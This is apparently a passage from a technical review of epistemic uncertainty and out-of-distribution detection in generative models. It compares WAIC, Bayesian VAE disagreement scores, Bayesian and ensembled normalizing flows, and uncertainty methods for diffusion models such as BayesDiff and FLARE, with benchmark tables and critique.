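An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation as one model, both to train and to use. Bomatter and colleagues report that a modern flow-matching model of small images took about 20 hours to train, and computing likelihoods took about 6 minutes per 1,000 images. Comparing their method with WAIC required four more models for each training set and about 400 extra hours of computing.

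WAIC quickly became a standard point of comparison. Nalisnick and colleagues cited the first version in 2018 as evidence that generative models can detect OOD inputs with a different score. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato counted it among three state-of-the-art unsupervised methods, although it did poorly in their tests.

In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues included WAIC only as an additional baseline. Their ensemble of five models trained on CIFAR-10 reached 33.2% against SVHN, better than a single model's 10.5% but still worse than guessing. They suggest that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, so the models would disagree less, and WAIC relies on that disagreement. If they are right, the original result on SVHN depended heavily on how widely Glow's likelihoods vary from one training run to the next.

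## How does a Bayesian variational autoencoder measure its own ignorance?

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's score depends only on how much the models' likelihoods for an input differ, whereas WAIC also includes the mean log-likelihood. Their Bayesian VAE samples these models from an approximate posterior over one network's weights instead of training separate networks.

### Drawing decoders from the posterior

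Nobody can write down the posterior over a neural decoder's weights exactly, but its shape is known up to a constant. It is proportional to exp(−U(θ)), where

U(θ) = −Σ log p(xᵢ|θ) − log p(θ)

U is low for weights that fit the training data well and have high probability under the prior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats U as the height of a landscape and the weights as the position of a ball rolling over it. The ball has momentum, so it travels far between samples and can climb out of a valley. If a computer could simulate the motion exactly, with a fresh random push from time to time, the positions it recorded would be samples from the posterior.

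Each step of the simulation needs the slope of U, which depends on the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) estimates the slope from a small random batch instead. The errors in these estimates would push the ball around and distort the samples, so Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) added friction to counteract them. Raya (2020), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, writes the update in terms of a velocity v:

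v ← (1 − α)v − η∇Ũ(θ) + Gaussian noise

θ ← θ + v

Here ∇Ũ is the estimated slope, η is the learning rate and α is the friction. Without the noise term, this is gradient descent with momentum, a standard way to train networks, so the sampler works much like ordinary training with added noise.

Because of two approximations, the samples do not follow the true posterior exactly. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use the ELBO in place of the exact log-likelihood. SGHMC also skips the step in which the exact method accepts or rejects each move, because that step would need the whole dataset. Raya notes that skipping it leaves a bias that grows with the step size.

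Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato discard the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and then store the weights after every later epoch. These weight samples all come from one continuous run, so neighbouring samples may be more alike than independent draws would be.

### One encoder or several

A VAE also needs an encoder, because the likelihood estimate averages over codes that the encoder proposes. In the first version of the Bayesian VAE, the optimiser trains one encoder as usual and SGHMC samples only the decoder, so all M decoders share the same encoder.

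The second version samples the encoder's weights too, which gives M pairs of encoders and decoders. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato introduced it because a single encoder can assign the wrong codes to an unfamiliar image with high confidence. They admit that a distribution over encoders may seem odd. The encoder is used to estimate the likelihood, but it plays no part in defining the model's distribution over images. Two pairs can therefore give different likelihood estimates for an image because their decoders define different densities, or because one encoder produced worse codes. The second kind of difference may still help to detect unfamiliar images, but it is not uncertainty about the density.

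### The disagreement score

The score compares the M likelihoods for one input after rescaling them to add up to one:

D = 1 / Σ wₘ², where wₘ = p(x|θₘ) / Σ p(x|θⱼ)

If all the models give the input the same likelihood, every weight is 1/M and D equals M. If one model gives it a far higher likelihood than the rest, D is close to 1. The name "disagreement score" is misleading because D is high when the models agree. The detector flags inputs with a low D.

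The following table shows two images scored by five models:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods | −100.0, −100.2, −99.9, −100.1, −100.0 | −90, −105, −97, −115, −93.2 |
| Mean log-likelihood | −100.04 | −100.04 |
| Largest weight w | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| D | 4.95 | 1.08 |

The mean is the same for both images, but D is near its maximum of 5 for the first and near its minimum of 1 for the second.

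Any factor that multiplies all five likelihoods equally cancels out of the weights. A change of coordinates therefore affects neither D nor the variance of the log-likelihoods. D also stays the same if a plain background raises an image's log-likelihood by 1,000 nats under every model. This removes the main cause of the high scores for simple images, provided that simplicity raises the likelihood by the same factor under every model. The cancellation also hides any error that all the models share.

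### How much an input would change the posterior

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato justify the score by asking what would happen if the input joined the training set. Bayes' rule would multiply the probability of each parameter setting θ by p(x|θ)/p(x|D), where D here stands for the training data. The M samples each start with probability 1/M, and the update changes these probabilities to the weights wₘ. In the example, adding the first image would leave each model with a probability between 0.17 and 0.23, while adding the second would give a single model a probability of 0.96.

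Statisticians call this score the effective sample size. It estimates how many independent draws from the new posterior the reweighted old samples are worth. A value of 1.08 means that the five old samples describe the new posterior little better than one sample would.

The score is also linked to the joint predictions discussed earlier, because observing one copy of an input multiplies the averaged probability of a second copy by M/D. That factor is 1.01 for the first image and 4.6 for the second. For the coin that had landed heads once and tails once, the equivalent factor was 1.2, since one more head raised the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6.

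Active learning uses the same idea to choose which examples to add to a training set, often because each new example is expensive. It looks for the examples that would change the posterior most, and an OOD detector looks for the same inputs to reject them. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato prove that D is highest when the KL divergence from the old posterior to the new one is lowest, and lowest when that divergence is highest, as long as no weight falls to zero.

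The proof covers only the extremes, and the two measures can rank other inputs differently. If the lowest log-likelihood for the second image were −215 instead of −115, the KL divergence would rise from 8.5 to 28.5 nats, but D would still be 1.08.

An informative input can come from the same source as the training data. A model of clothing could learn a great deal from a rare kind of shoe. D measures how much the model would learn from an input, so it detects OOD inputs only if the model would usually learn more from them than from ordinary ones.

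### Digits, photographs and missing clothes

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compared both versions with four other scores, all using VAEs with the same convolutional architecture. One was a likelihood ratio, which subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model trained on noisy images. Another, WAIC, used five independently trained VAEs.

| AUROC | FashionMNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing |
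|---|---|---|---|
| D, shared encoder | 90.4% | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| D, sampled encoders | 92.1% | 81.4% | 68.3% |
| Likelihood | 55.7% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 61.7% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Typicality | 48.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| WAIC | 54.1% | 29.3% | 44.6% |

The disagreement score performed best in every comparison by a wide margin, but 81.4% on SVHN against CIFAR-10 still leaves many errors. At a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate was 31%.

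In the held-out clothing test, the model trained on eight of FashionMNIST's ten classes, and the other two served as OOD data. The test was repeated for five held-out pairs, including trousers with T-shirts and bags with ankle boots. This is closer to a test of ignorance than the other two tests, because the OOD images have the same format and style as the training images but belong to classes missing from the training data. The score also did worst here, at 69.3%. A new kind of clothing shares many features with the old ones, so the training data may determine much of its likelihood, but a user would still want to know that the training data contained no bags.

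Sampling the encoder helped slightly on the first two tests and hurt slightly on the third. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato suggest that a distribution over encoders is useful when the new data look very different from the training data, while one fixed encoder generalises better when they look similar. The differences are only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, so the evidence for their explanation is weak.

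### Detecting unfamiliar codes

Some applications search among a VAE's codes instead of inputs. For example, a chemist might train a VAE on known molecules, then look for a code that decodes to a molecule with some useful property. The search can reach regions where the decoder produces nonsense. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato therefore extend the score to a code z by decoding it into 32 inputs and averaging D over them.

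This is hard to test because the codes aren't labeled as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The researchers drew 10,000 codes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 in each dimension, compared with 1 for the prior. They decoded the codes into images and used mutual information to measure how much five FashionMNIST classifiers disagreed about each image's class. They treated the half of the codes with the least disagreement as in-distribution.

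On this test, D clearly outperformed two other scores, one based on the code's distance from the typical shell of the prior and the other on its density among the training codes. But the labels favour D because they come from disagreement among classifiers, so the test mostly measures whether the members of one ensemble disagree about the same images as the members of another. Nearly all the codes, including those labelled in-distribution, also lie far outside the region the prior covers, so a score based on distance from the prior had little chance of matching the labels. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato present the protocol as only a first step.

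### Three ways to sample a decoder

Glazunov and Zarras tested whether the results depend on how the posterior samples are drawn. They kept SGHMC and added two other inference methods, applying all three to the decoder only:

- Bayes by Backpropagation gives every weight its own Gaussian and trains the means and widths together. It maximises an ELBO that covers the weights as well as the codes.
- SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian, trains the network almost as usual and fits one Gaussian to the weights it passes through on the way.

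They drew 200 models from each posterior and tested both pairs of datasets in both directions. They also introduced two scores. The first is the entropy of the weights, −Σ w log w, which, like D, is high when the models agree. The second is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, which is high when the models disagree. In the earlier example, the first image has an entropy of 1.60 nats and a standard deviation of 0.11, and the second has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a standard deviation of 10.1.

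These are the AUROCs with SGHMC:

| Training data, test data | Averaged likelihood | WAIC | D | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 40.4% | 55.8% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 60.4% | 62.4% | 80.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 62.2% | 85.3% | 87.9% | 94.7% |

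The results for D are close to those of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato on the two tests the papers share. All three disagreement scores work in both directions, but the likelihood does not. The standard deviation performs best of the three, and it did about as well with Bayes by Backpropagation, again scoring 99.6% on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

With SWAG, the standard deviation across the sampled models reached only 19.9% on that test. It was usually higher for clothes, which were in the training data, than for digits, which were not. Yet the entropy of the same 200 models' likelihoods reached 82.5%, and D reached 80.0%.

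The two kinds of score can differ this much because they treat bad models differently. A model that gives an image an extremely low likelihood has a weight of almost zero, so it barely affects D or the entropy, but it can dominate the standard deviation. Changing the −115 in the earlier example to −215 raises the standard deviation from 10.1 to 53.4. If SWAG's Gaussian included some network weights that fit the training data poorly, those models could have produced large standard deviations on images of ordinary clothes. This explanation is plausible, but Glazunov and Zarras do not test it.

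The standard deviation's sensitivity helps when every sample fits well. Log-likelihoods of whole images can easily differ by tens of nats between models. D is then close to 1 whether the differences are moderate or enormous, but the standard deviation still grows with them.

### Why WAIC did worse

WAIC used the same 200 models as the other scores, so a poor set of samples cannot explain why it did so much worse with SGHMC. Glazunov and Zarras attribute the result to the mean log-likelihood in WAIC. Log-likelihoods vary widely from one image to the next, especially for models trained on complex data, and this variation outweighs the smaller differences between models on a single image. Scores that measure only the spread across models do not have this problem.

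Their explanation fits the results for SGHMC and Bayes by Backpropagation, where the standard deviation works almost perfectly on MNIST digits and WAIC does not. It fits SWAG less well, because WAIC and the standard deviation have the same AUROC on both greyscale tests, 19.90% and 80.37%. This match suggests that the variance almost completely determined WAIC's ranking, and that WAIC failed on the digits because the variance tended to rank the images in the wrong order.

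The WAIC formula printed in the paper also differs from the one Choi and colleagues used. The printed formula subtracts the variance of p(x|θ) from its mean, whereas the original uses log p(x|θ) in both places. An image with a log-likelihood of −230 has a likelihood of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the variance would be around 10⁻²⁰⁰ and subtracting it would have no practical effect. WAIC would then rank images in the same order as the averaged likelihood.

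The reported results do not follow that pattern. With Bayes by Backpropagation, WAIC had an AUROC of 59.5% on FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 40.4% for the averaged likelihood. The researchers therefore probably computed WAIC with logarithms and misprinted the formula. If so, the comparison with WAIC is still valid.

### The cost of a posterior

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato expected a Bayesian VAE to cost little more to train than an ordinary one, since a step of SGHMC costs about as much as a step of gradient descent. They did allow that the sampler might need more steps. Glazunov and Zarras measured how long each method took to reach the likelihoods of an ordinary VAE:

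| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 345 minutes |
| SWAG | 371 minutes |
| SGHMC | 1,473 minutes |
| Bayes by Backpropagation | 1,628 minutes |

The two methods that gave the best detectors took more than four times as long as ordinary training. Glazunov and Zarras point out that this is still faster than training more than five separate VAEs. The saving applies only to training, because scoring an image with 200 sampled decoders requires 200 likelihood estimates, each averaged over several codes.

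### A retest with different decoders

Raya's thesis independently tested whether the Bayesian VAE, trained only on healthy tissue, could find tumours in microscope images. It used SGHMC to sample the weights of both the encoder and the decoder, and kept the last ten samples.

| Training data, test data | Likelihood, one VAE | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST (Bernoulli decoder) | 59.9% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
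| FashionMNIST, MNIST (Gaussian decoder) | 99.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 11.9% | 34.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Healthy tissue, tumour (Camelyon) | 14.7% | 45.8% | 39.9% |

The first row confirms the earlier results on FashionMNIST. The second row uses the same data but replaces the decoder's Bernoulli distribution for each pixel, which suits black-and-white pixels, with a Gaussian. A single VAE's likelihood then separates clothes from digits almost perfectly, and both disagreement scores do worse. So part of the failure that the Bayesian VAE seemed to fix came from the choice of decoder, not from the use of point estimates.

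On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, disagreement between Raya's models was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, because the models usually agreed more about SVHN's house numbers than about new CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Glazunov and Zarras had reported 92.5% for the standard deviation on the same pair. They used Bernoulli decoders, sampled only the decoder and drew 200 models, while Raya used Gaussian decoders for the colour images and drew ten samples of both the encoder and the decoder. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but Raya's result shows that premise 3, that models differ most on unfamiliar inputs, can fail for a Bayesian VAE too.

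Raya reports one better score on this pair, an AUROC of 72.1% for the entropy of the weights. But the same score is only 10.1% on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where D works well. Entropy and D should both be low when models disagree, so the thesis appears to have treated high entropy as the sign of disagreement. Correcting this would turn the 72.1% into 27.9%, in line with the other two scores.

The disagreement scores did no better on the Camelyon tissue images, where every pixel of a tumour image shows tumour tissue. Both scores stayed below 50%, while a detector that combined five statistics from a single ordinary VAE reached 84.3%.

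Raya also calculated the disagreement scores for ten separately trained VAEs, which helps separate the effect of the score from that of the posterior. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, with Bernoulli decoders, D reached 96.5% for the separate VAEs and 94.7% for the Bayesian VAE. Both sets of models failed on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gains over WAIC in the earlier papers therefore probably come more from dropping the mean than from sampling from a posterior. The posterior samples mainly saved computation, since Raya estimates that the ten separate models needed about ten times as much.

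### Small images and larger models

Most dataset pairs in these benchmarks differ in many ways, such as subject, background, contrast and complexity, and a score could respond to any of them. Glazunov and Zarras also chose their two scores after seeing how the existing ones performed on the same four datasets they then used to report results. Varying the number of training images would have tested the link between the scores and ignorance more directly, but neither they nor Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato did this.

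Work from 2025 has begun to sample the weights of somewhat larger VAEs. In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) build on the fact that many different weight settings define exactly the same network. In a simple network, for example, doubling one weight and halving the next can leave the output unchanged. They argue that a posterior approximation with an independent Gaussian for each weight represents such dependencies between weights badly. Their method separates changes to the weights that leave the training loss the same from changes that alter it, and gives each group its own variance. The model can then be very uncertain away from the data without fitting the data worse.

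The researchers trained a VAE with 6.5 million parameters on images of faces, then drew 32 decoders with VIKING and 32 with IVON, a leading method that treats the weights as independent. To imitate unfamiliar inputs, they drew codes from a Gaussian with twice the variance of the prior. For each code, they measured how much the decoded image's pixels varied across each method's 32 decoders. This variation clearly separated the ordinary codes from the unfamiliar ones with VIKING but not with IVON.

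Both methods started from the same trained VAE, so the contrast is good evidence that the approximation to the posterior affects what disagreement can detect. However, the experiment differs from those in the earlier papers because it measures disagreement about what to generate from a given code rather than about the likelihood of a given face. The unfamiliar codes are also artificial.

Recent work has extended the idea beyond VAEs. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) adapts it to Bayesian classifiers by comparing a network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Its scores outperformed mutual information in several OOD tests and matched it in the rest, but the experiments still used MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) works with much larger images, applying a Laplace approximation to the last layer of diffusion models trained on ImageNet at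 up to 256 by 256 pixels. It scores the uncertainty of generated images, and those with high uncertainty tended to contain visible faults.

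## How is epistemic uncertainty estimated in flow and diffusion models?

Work on flows mostly addresses uncertainty in the density a model assigns to an existing input, because a flow computes that density exactly. An error bar on the density shows how far the model's value could be from the truth. Work on diffusion models mostly addresses uncertainty in generated samples, which depends on whether other models that fit the data equally well would have produced much the same thing.

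Uncertainty about the density can differ from uncertainty about which sample a given noise value produces. For example, one model of human height might turn a standard Gaussian number z into a height of 170 + 7z cm, and another might turn it into 170 − 7z cm. Both define the same Gaussian, so they assign the same density to every height. But from z = 1, one model produces 177 cm and the other 163 cm. This cannot happen with two exact diffusion models that sample with the probability-flow ODE, because the data distribution determines their path from noise to data.

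### From a density curve to a band

A single flow assigns one density to each input. When several flows are trained on the same data, the mean of their densities at each input gives a central value, and the standard deviation gives an error bar.

Particle physicists want uncertainty bands because they use generative models as fast substitutes for simulations of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. In *Understanding Event-Generation Networks via Uncertainties*, Bellagente, Haußmann and colleagues (2021) point out that a generated sample contains no information about how limited the training data were. Training many networks and comparing them would recover that information, but the researchers consider this unrealistic for most applications.

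Their alternative is a Bayesian invertible network, which is a flow with a distribution over its weights. Each layer of the flow splits its input into two halves, then rescales and shifts each half by amounts that small subnetworks compute from the other half. In the Bayesian version, every weight in these subnetworks has its own Gaussian, and training maximises

average over q of Σ log p(xₙ|θ) − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

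Here q is the approximate posterior and p(θ) is the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The KL term keeps the Gaussians close to the prior, so a weight that the data barely constrain keeps a wide distribution. The error bar is the spread of densities across weights drawn from q. Bayes by Backpropagation does the same for VAEs, and Fadel and colleagues' criticism of independent Gaussians applies to both methods.

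Bellagente and colleagues tested the network on 300,000 points from a known density on the unit square, p(x, y) = 2x. The error bar was larger relative to the density where the density was low, and it covered the difference between the fitted and true densities well. They left out a margin of 0.1 at each edge, where the network is unstable and the uncertainty becomes very large.

The absolute size of the error bar was smallest near x = 0.45, which is surprising at first. If the network worked like a histogram, the error would grow with the square root of the density and so rise steadily with x. A straight-line fit explains the minimum. A density ax + b on the interval from 0 to 1 must have a total area of one, so b = 1 − a/2 and

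p(x) = 1 + a(x − ½)

If the slope a is uncertain, the standard deviation of the density is |x − ½| times the standard deviation of a. It is zero at the midpoint, x = ½, because the line pivots there. Bellagente and colleagues conclude that the network learns a density much as a physicist fits a function with a few parameters, not by counting events in each region. The error bar at one point therefore depends on data from elsewhere and on the shapes the network can easily form, so a narrow error bar does not guarantee many training examples nearby.

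*Generative Networks for Precision Enthusiasts* (2021) applies the same design to more realistic collisions, which produce a Z boson and one, two or three jets (sprays of particles).

### Ensembles of flows

Berry and Meger (2023), in *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, estimate epistemic uncertainty with ensembles of flows that predict an outcome from an input, such as the next state of a simulated robot. To avoid training separate flows, they create each ensemble's members with fixed dropout masks, each of which switches off a different set of units. They tested the ensembles in active learning on a sine curve, a windy grid world and two simulated control tasks. The ensembles captured complicated outcome distributions and still gave accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

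Mutual information would measure how much the ensemble members disagree, but it depends on the entropy of their averaged prediction, which has no simple formula. The KL divergence between members is easier to compute in a flow, because applying the same invertible transformation to two distributions does not change the KL divergence between them. If the members share the transformation but start from different Gaussians, called base distributions, the divergence between their predictions equals the divergence between those Gaussians.

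*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (2023) uses this fact to replace random sampling with exact distances between pairs of members. For example, the KL divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂ is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). The calculation is fast, but an ensemble whose members share a transformation does not capture uncertainty about that transformation.

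### Does the band cover the error?

An error bar should contain the true density about as often as it promises to. One way to check is with a goodness-of-fit test, which asks whether new data could plausibly have come from the fitted density. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, explain why every fitted model eventually fails the ordinary form of this test. Even if a model has the right form, with P parameters and N training points the expected KL divergence from the true density to the fitted one is about

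P / (2N)

For a Gaussian with two parameters fitted to 1,000 points, this error is 0.001 nats per test point. It adds up to 0.1 nats of evidence against the model over 100 test points, and 10 nats over 10,000. Physicists who use the fitted density to represent known processes could mistake this error for a sign of a new particle.

The remedy is to let the density vary within its error bars and reject the model only if no density within them fits the data. *An end-to-end pipeline for uncertainty-aware validation of generative AI*, from 2025, does this with an ensemble of flows. In a related approach, Badaracco and colleagues combined trained flows fᵢ into a weighted sum, Σ wᵢfᵢ(x), and treated the weights wᵢ as uncertain. The flows stay fixed, so the error bars can cover the true density only if some weighted sum of the flows matches it. Even ensembles of about a hundred flows captured only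 part of the uncertainty.

They had more success with a mixture of Gaussians, a simpler density model in which they could let all the parameters vary. They trained it on 100,000 points from a known two-dimensional density. The ordinary test was reliable only up to about 10,000 test points, while a version that estimated the uncertainty by refitting the mixture to simulated training sets was reliable up to 200,000. On particle jets described by four numbers each, the improved test was reliable up to 20,000 points.

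This is a stricter standard than a high AUROC, because the error bars must be the right size as well as larger for unfamiliar inputs. They cover only uncertainty from limited data and randomness in training. When Badaracco and colleagues described the jets using a mixture with too few components, allowing for uncertainty could not make up for the missing components.

### Separating noise from ignorance

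At step t of generating an image, a diffusion model's network, called the denoiser, estimates the noise ε_θ(xₜ, t) in the current image xₜ. The sampler then computes

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ − bₜε_θ(xₜ, t) + fresh noise

The numbers aₜ and bₜ are fixed in advance, as is the variance σₜ² of the fresh noise. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, split the uncertainty in this step with the law of total covariance:

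Cov(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) = E_θ[Cov(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, θ)] + Cov_θ(E[xₜ₋₁|xₜ, θ])

For this sampler, the two terms become

Cov(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) = σₜ²I + bₜ² Cov_θ[ε_θ(xₜ, t)]

where I is the identity matrix. The term σₜ²I is aleatoric, since the fresh noise would remain even if the right weights were known. The other term is epistemic and measures how much the denoiser's output varies across plausible weights.

The variance among finished samples combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example, if a program draws a new mean from the posterior for every height it generates, the heights have a variance of 49 + 49/n, or 58.8 when n = 5. Someone who saw only the 58.8 could not tell whether the model lacked data or people's heights really varied that much.

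Holding the noise fixed separates the two sources of variance. If the program generates μ + 7z with a new posterior draw of μ each time but the same z, the output varies only because μ is uncertain, and its variance is 49/n.

Calling the noise added at each sampling step aleatoric is partly a convention. A deterministic sampler adds no noise after the start, so all the variety in its samples comes from the starting noise. The aleatoric term in each step is therefore zero, even though the training photographs are just as varied.

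### Varying only the last layer

Large diffusion models have hundreds of millions of weights, too many for a full posterior. *BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies a Laplace approximation to only the last layer of the denoiser. It draws new last-layer weights at every denoising step and tracks the variance of each pixel through to the finished image. Gupta and colleagues object that this variance includes the sampler's noise as well as uncertainty about the weights.

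In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues use the same approximation to draw five sets of last-layer weights. They generate an image with each set, keeping the weights fixed throughout and starting from the same noise each time. A pretrained image network, CLIP, converts the images into lists of features. The score is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to these features, so it is high when the images differ in content. Comparing pixels worked poorly because the score then mostly separated cluttered backgrounds from plain ones, a problem BayesDiff also had.

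The last layer contains about 14,000 of the 421 million weights in ADM and about 18,000 of the 500 million in UViT, less than 0.004% in each case. All the other weights stay at their trained values.

To test the score, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with each of the two ImageNet-trained models and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They compared this selection with other ways of choosing 10,000 images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the features of the chosen images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

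| Images kept | FID, ADM | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | – | – | – |
| Lowest BayesDiff uncertainty | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Lowest score of Jazbec and colleagues | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Highest realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Choosing images by likelihood was slightly worse than choosing at random. Simple images with clean backgrounds got higher likelihoods, a bias that also undermines OOD detection. BayesDiff helped only a little, while Jazbec and colleagues' score clearly improved both FID and precision.

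The realism score measures how close a generated image is to real ones in feature space, without using uncertainty, and it did better than the uncertainty score on precision. Combining the two lowered the FID on UViT to 7.60, better than either achieved alone. Their rankings were only weakly correlated (−0.27), so the uncertainty score contains information that closeness to real images does not.

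The score therefore detects poor images, and the least uncertain images looked like standard examples of their class. These results do not show how well the score measures epistemic uncertainty. The researchers estimated the posterior's width from 1% or 2% of the training images and did not tune the prior, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size. The method also starts from the noise that produces an image, so it cannot be applied directly to an existing photograph.

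Scoring an image this way takes 250 runs of the denoiser on top of the 50 needed to generate it. A version that uses less compute, with one extra image and 25 denoising steps, still reached an FID of 10.36 on ADM.

### Varying more of the network

*Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) uses a hypernetwork, an additional network that can produce many sets of weights for the diffusion model. Together, these sets act as an ensemble. The paper applies this method to problems such as super-resolution, where the model reconstructs a detailed image from a coarse one. Jazbec and colleagues note that the method gives no uncertainty estimates for models that generate images unconditionally or from a class label alone.

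*Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024) uses an efficient ensemble for diffusion models that generate from an input such as a class label. It estimates uncertainty for each label, not for each generated image. Jazbec and colleagues obtained a similar estimate by averaging their per-image scores within each class. The averages varied considerably between classes, so removing uncertain images removed more from some classes than from others, which may explain the lower recall in the table. Both the hypernetwork and the ensemble require retraining part of the diffusion model, whereas a Laplace approximation can be added to a model that is already trained.

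Another cheap way to vary a network is to leave dropout switched on while it generates. Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, run the denoiser several times at each step with different units switched off, and use the variance of its outputs, τₜ², as an estimate of uncertainty. They argue that this uncertainty acts as extra noise, which raises the variance of a step from σₜ² to

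σₜ² + κₜ²τₜ²

where κₜ is a constant set by the noise schedule. Their sampler therefore adjusts the noise it adds to compensate.

On QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules, the correction raised the share of generated molecules in which every atom had the right number of bonds. The share rose from 82.0% to 87.2% for a model called EDM. Two stronger models improved less, from 89.4% to 91.4% and from 87.3% to 88.4%.

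These results are evidence that the correction helps generate better molecules, but they are weaker evidence that τₜ² measures ignorance. Wan and colleagues also count noise in the training data as epistemic uncertainty, though most researchers would call it aleatoric. Their analysis treats the denoiser's errors at different steps as independent, but an ordinary sampler uses the same weights throughout, so it can repeat the same mistake at every step.

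In *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025) estimate epistemic uncertainty from one network that predicts a whole distribution for the noise. They leave the use of this estimate on out-of-distribution data to future work.

### Tracking uncertainty through every step

Gupta and colleagues calculate the epistemic term directly, without generating extra images. Their method, FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), starts with a Laplace approximation, which gives a covariance matrix Σ_θ for the weights. The variance is large in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the training loss.

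At each step, the method also needs Jₜ, the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to the weights. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the output by about JₜΔθ. The uncertainty that one step contributes is therefore bₜ²JₜΣ_θJₜᵀ, and FLARE adds up these contributions as the image forms:

Σₜ₋₁ = aₜ²Σₜ + bₜ²JₜΣ_θJₜᵀ

Here Σₜ is the epistemic covariance of the unfinished image, and it starts at zero. The term aₜ²Σₜ carries forward uncertainty from earlier steps. The calculation excludes the variance of the fresh noise. The finished sample's uncertainty score is the sum of the variances across its dimensions.

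The formula leaves out two effects. First, errors in xₜ can be correlated with errors in the denoiser's next output, because the sampler uses the same weights at every step. Gupta and colleagues measured this correlation in small models and found that including it changed the score by about 0.005% or less on average. Second, a change in xₜ changes the denoiser's output, which could correct an earlier error or make it worse.

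The full matrix Σ_θ is impractical for large networks. Even a network with 72,496 weights, the largest in these experiments, would need a matrix with more than five billion entries. FLARE therefore selects a random subset of weights from all the layers and holds the rest fixed. In one experiment, the subset had 4,412 weights.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the error from using m random weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The proof assumes that no small group of weights has too much influence and that the random subset contains at least as many weights as there are values in the training data. It does not cover the experiment with 4,412 weights, because the full training set there contained 640,000 values (8,000 series of 80 values each). The support for FLARE in that case comes from the experiments.

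### Samples between the modes

Gupta and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points from nine narrow Gaussians in a three-by-three grid. Neighbouring centres were 1 unit apart and each Gaussian had a standard deviation of 0.05, so real points almost never fell midway between two centres. The model still generated some points there.

BayesDiff gave these stray points low uncertainty. A version of FLARE restricted to the last layer, which contained only 66 of the network's 7,810 weights, gave them even lower uncertainty. FLARE applied to randomly chosen weights gave them high uncertainty, so a fixed threshold could remove them. The paper shows this contrast in plots, without numerical scores.

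Each Gaussian had 6,000 training points, which left little doubt that the space between the Gaussians should be nearly empty. The stray points therefore came from errors in the trained network more than from missing data. The experiment shows that uncertainty about the weights can help find such errors.

Gupta and colleagues also generated three kinds of synthetic time series: sine waves with two opposite shapes, chirps whose frequency rises, and sine waves that die away. They kept the least uncertain series and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the training data. For the first two tasks, they kept half and a quarter of the series. The table shows how much of the classifier's advantage over guessing disappeared after this filtering.

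| Task | BayesDiff | FLARE, last layer only | FLARE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13.4% | 47.2% | 93.1% |
| Chirps | 41.7% | 59.1% | 74.3% |
| Damped sine waves | 10.4% | −18.8% | 85.0% |

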